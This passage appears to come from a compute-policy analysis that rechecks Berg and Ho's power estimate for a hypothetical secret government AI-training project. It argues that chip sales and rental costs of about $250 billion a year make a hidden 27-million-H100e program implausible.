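Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They assume chips that get 40 percent more efficient every year, a PUE of 1.1 and 40 percent utilization. They seem to have counted only 40 percent of the chips' rated power, which is too low for a site that has to supply all of them at full load. At full rated power, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. With B200s, it would need about 27 gigawatts, as in the table.

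At the end of 2025, sales records alone ruled out a classified program of 27 million H100e in any country. Chip designers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide, or 22 million including untracked chips.

That argument no longer held a year later, because Nvidia alone had probably sold about 27 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The thought experiment also has the government pooling chips that private companies already own, which wouldn't change any sales records. In December 2026, the cost and disruption rule out the scenario. Renting 27 million H100e would cost about $250 billion a year, roughly twice the two intelligence toplines combined, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their customers would have noticed the loss of their computers.
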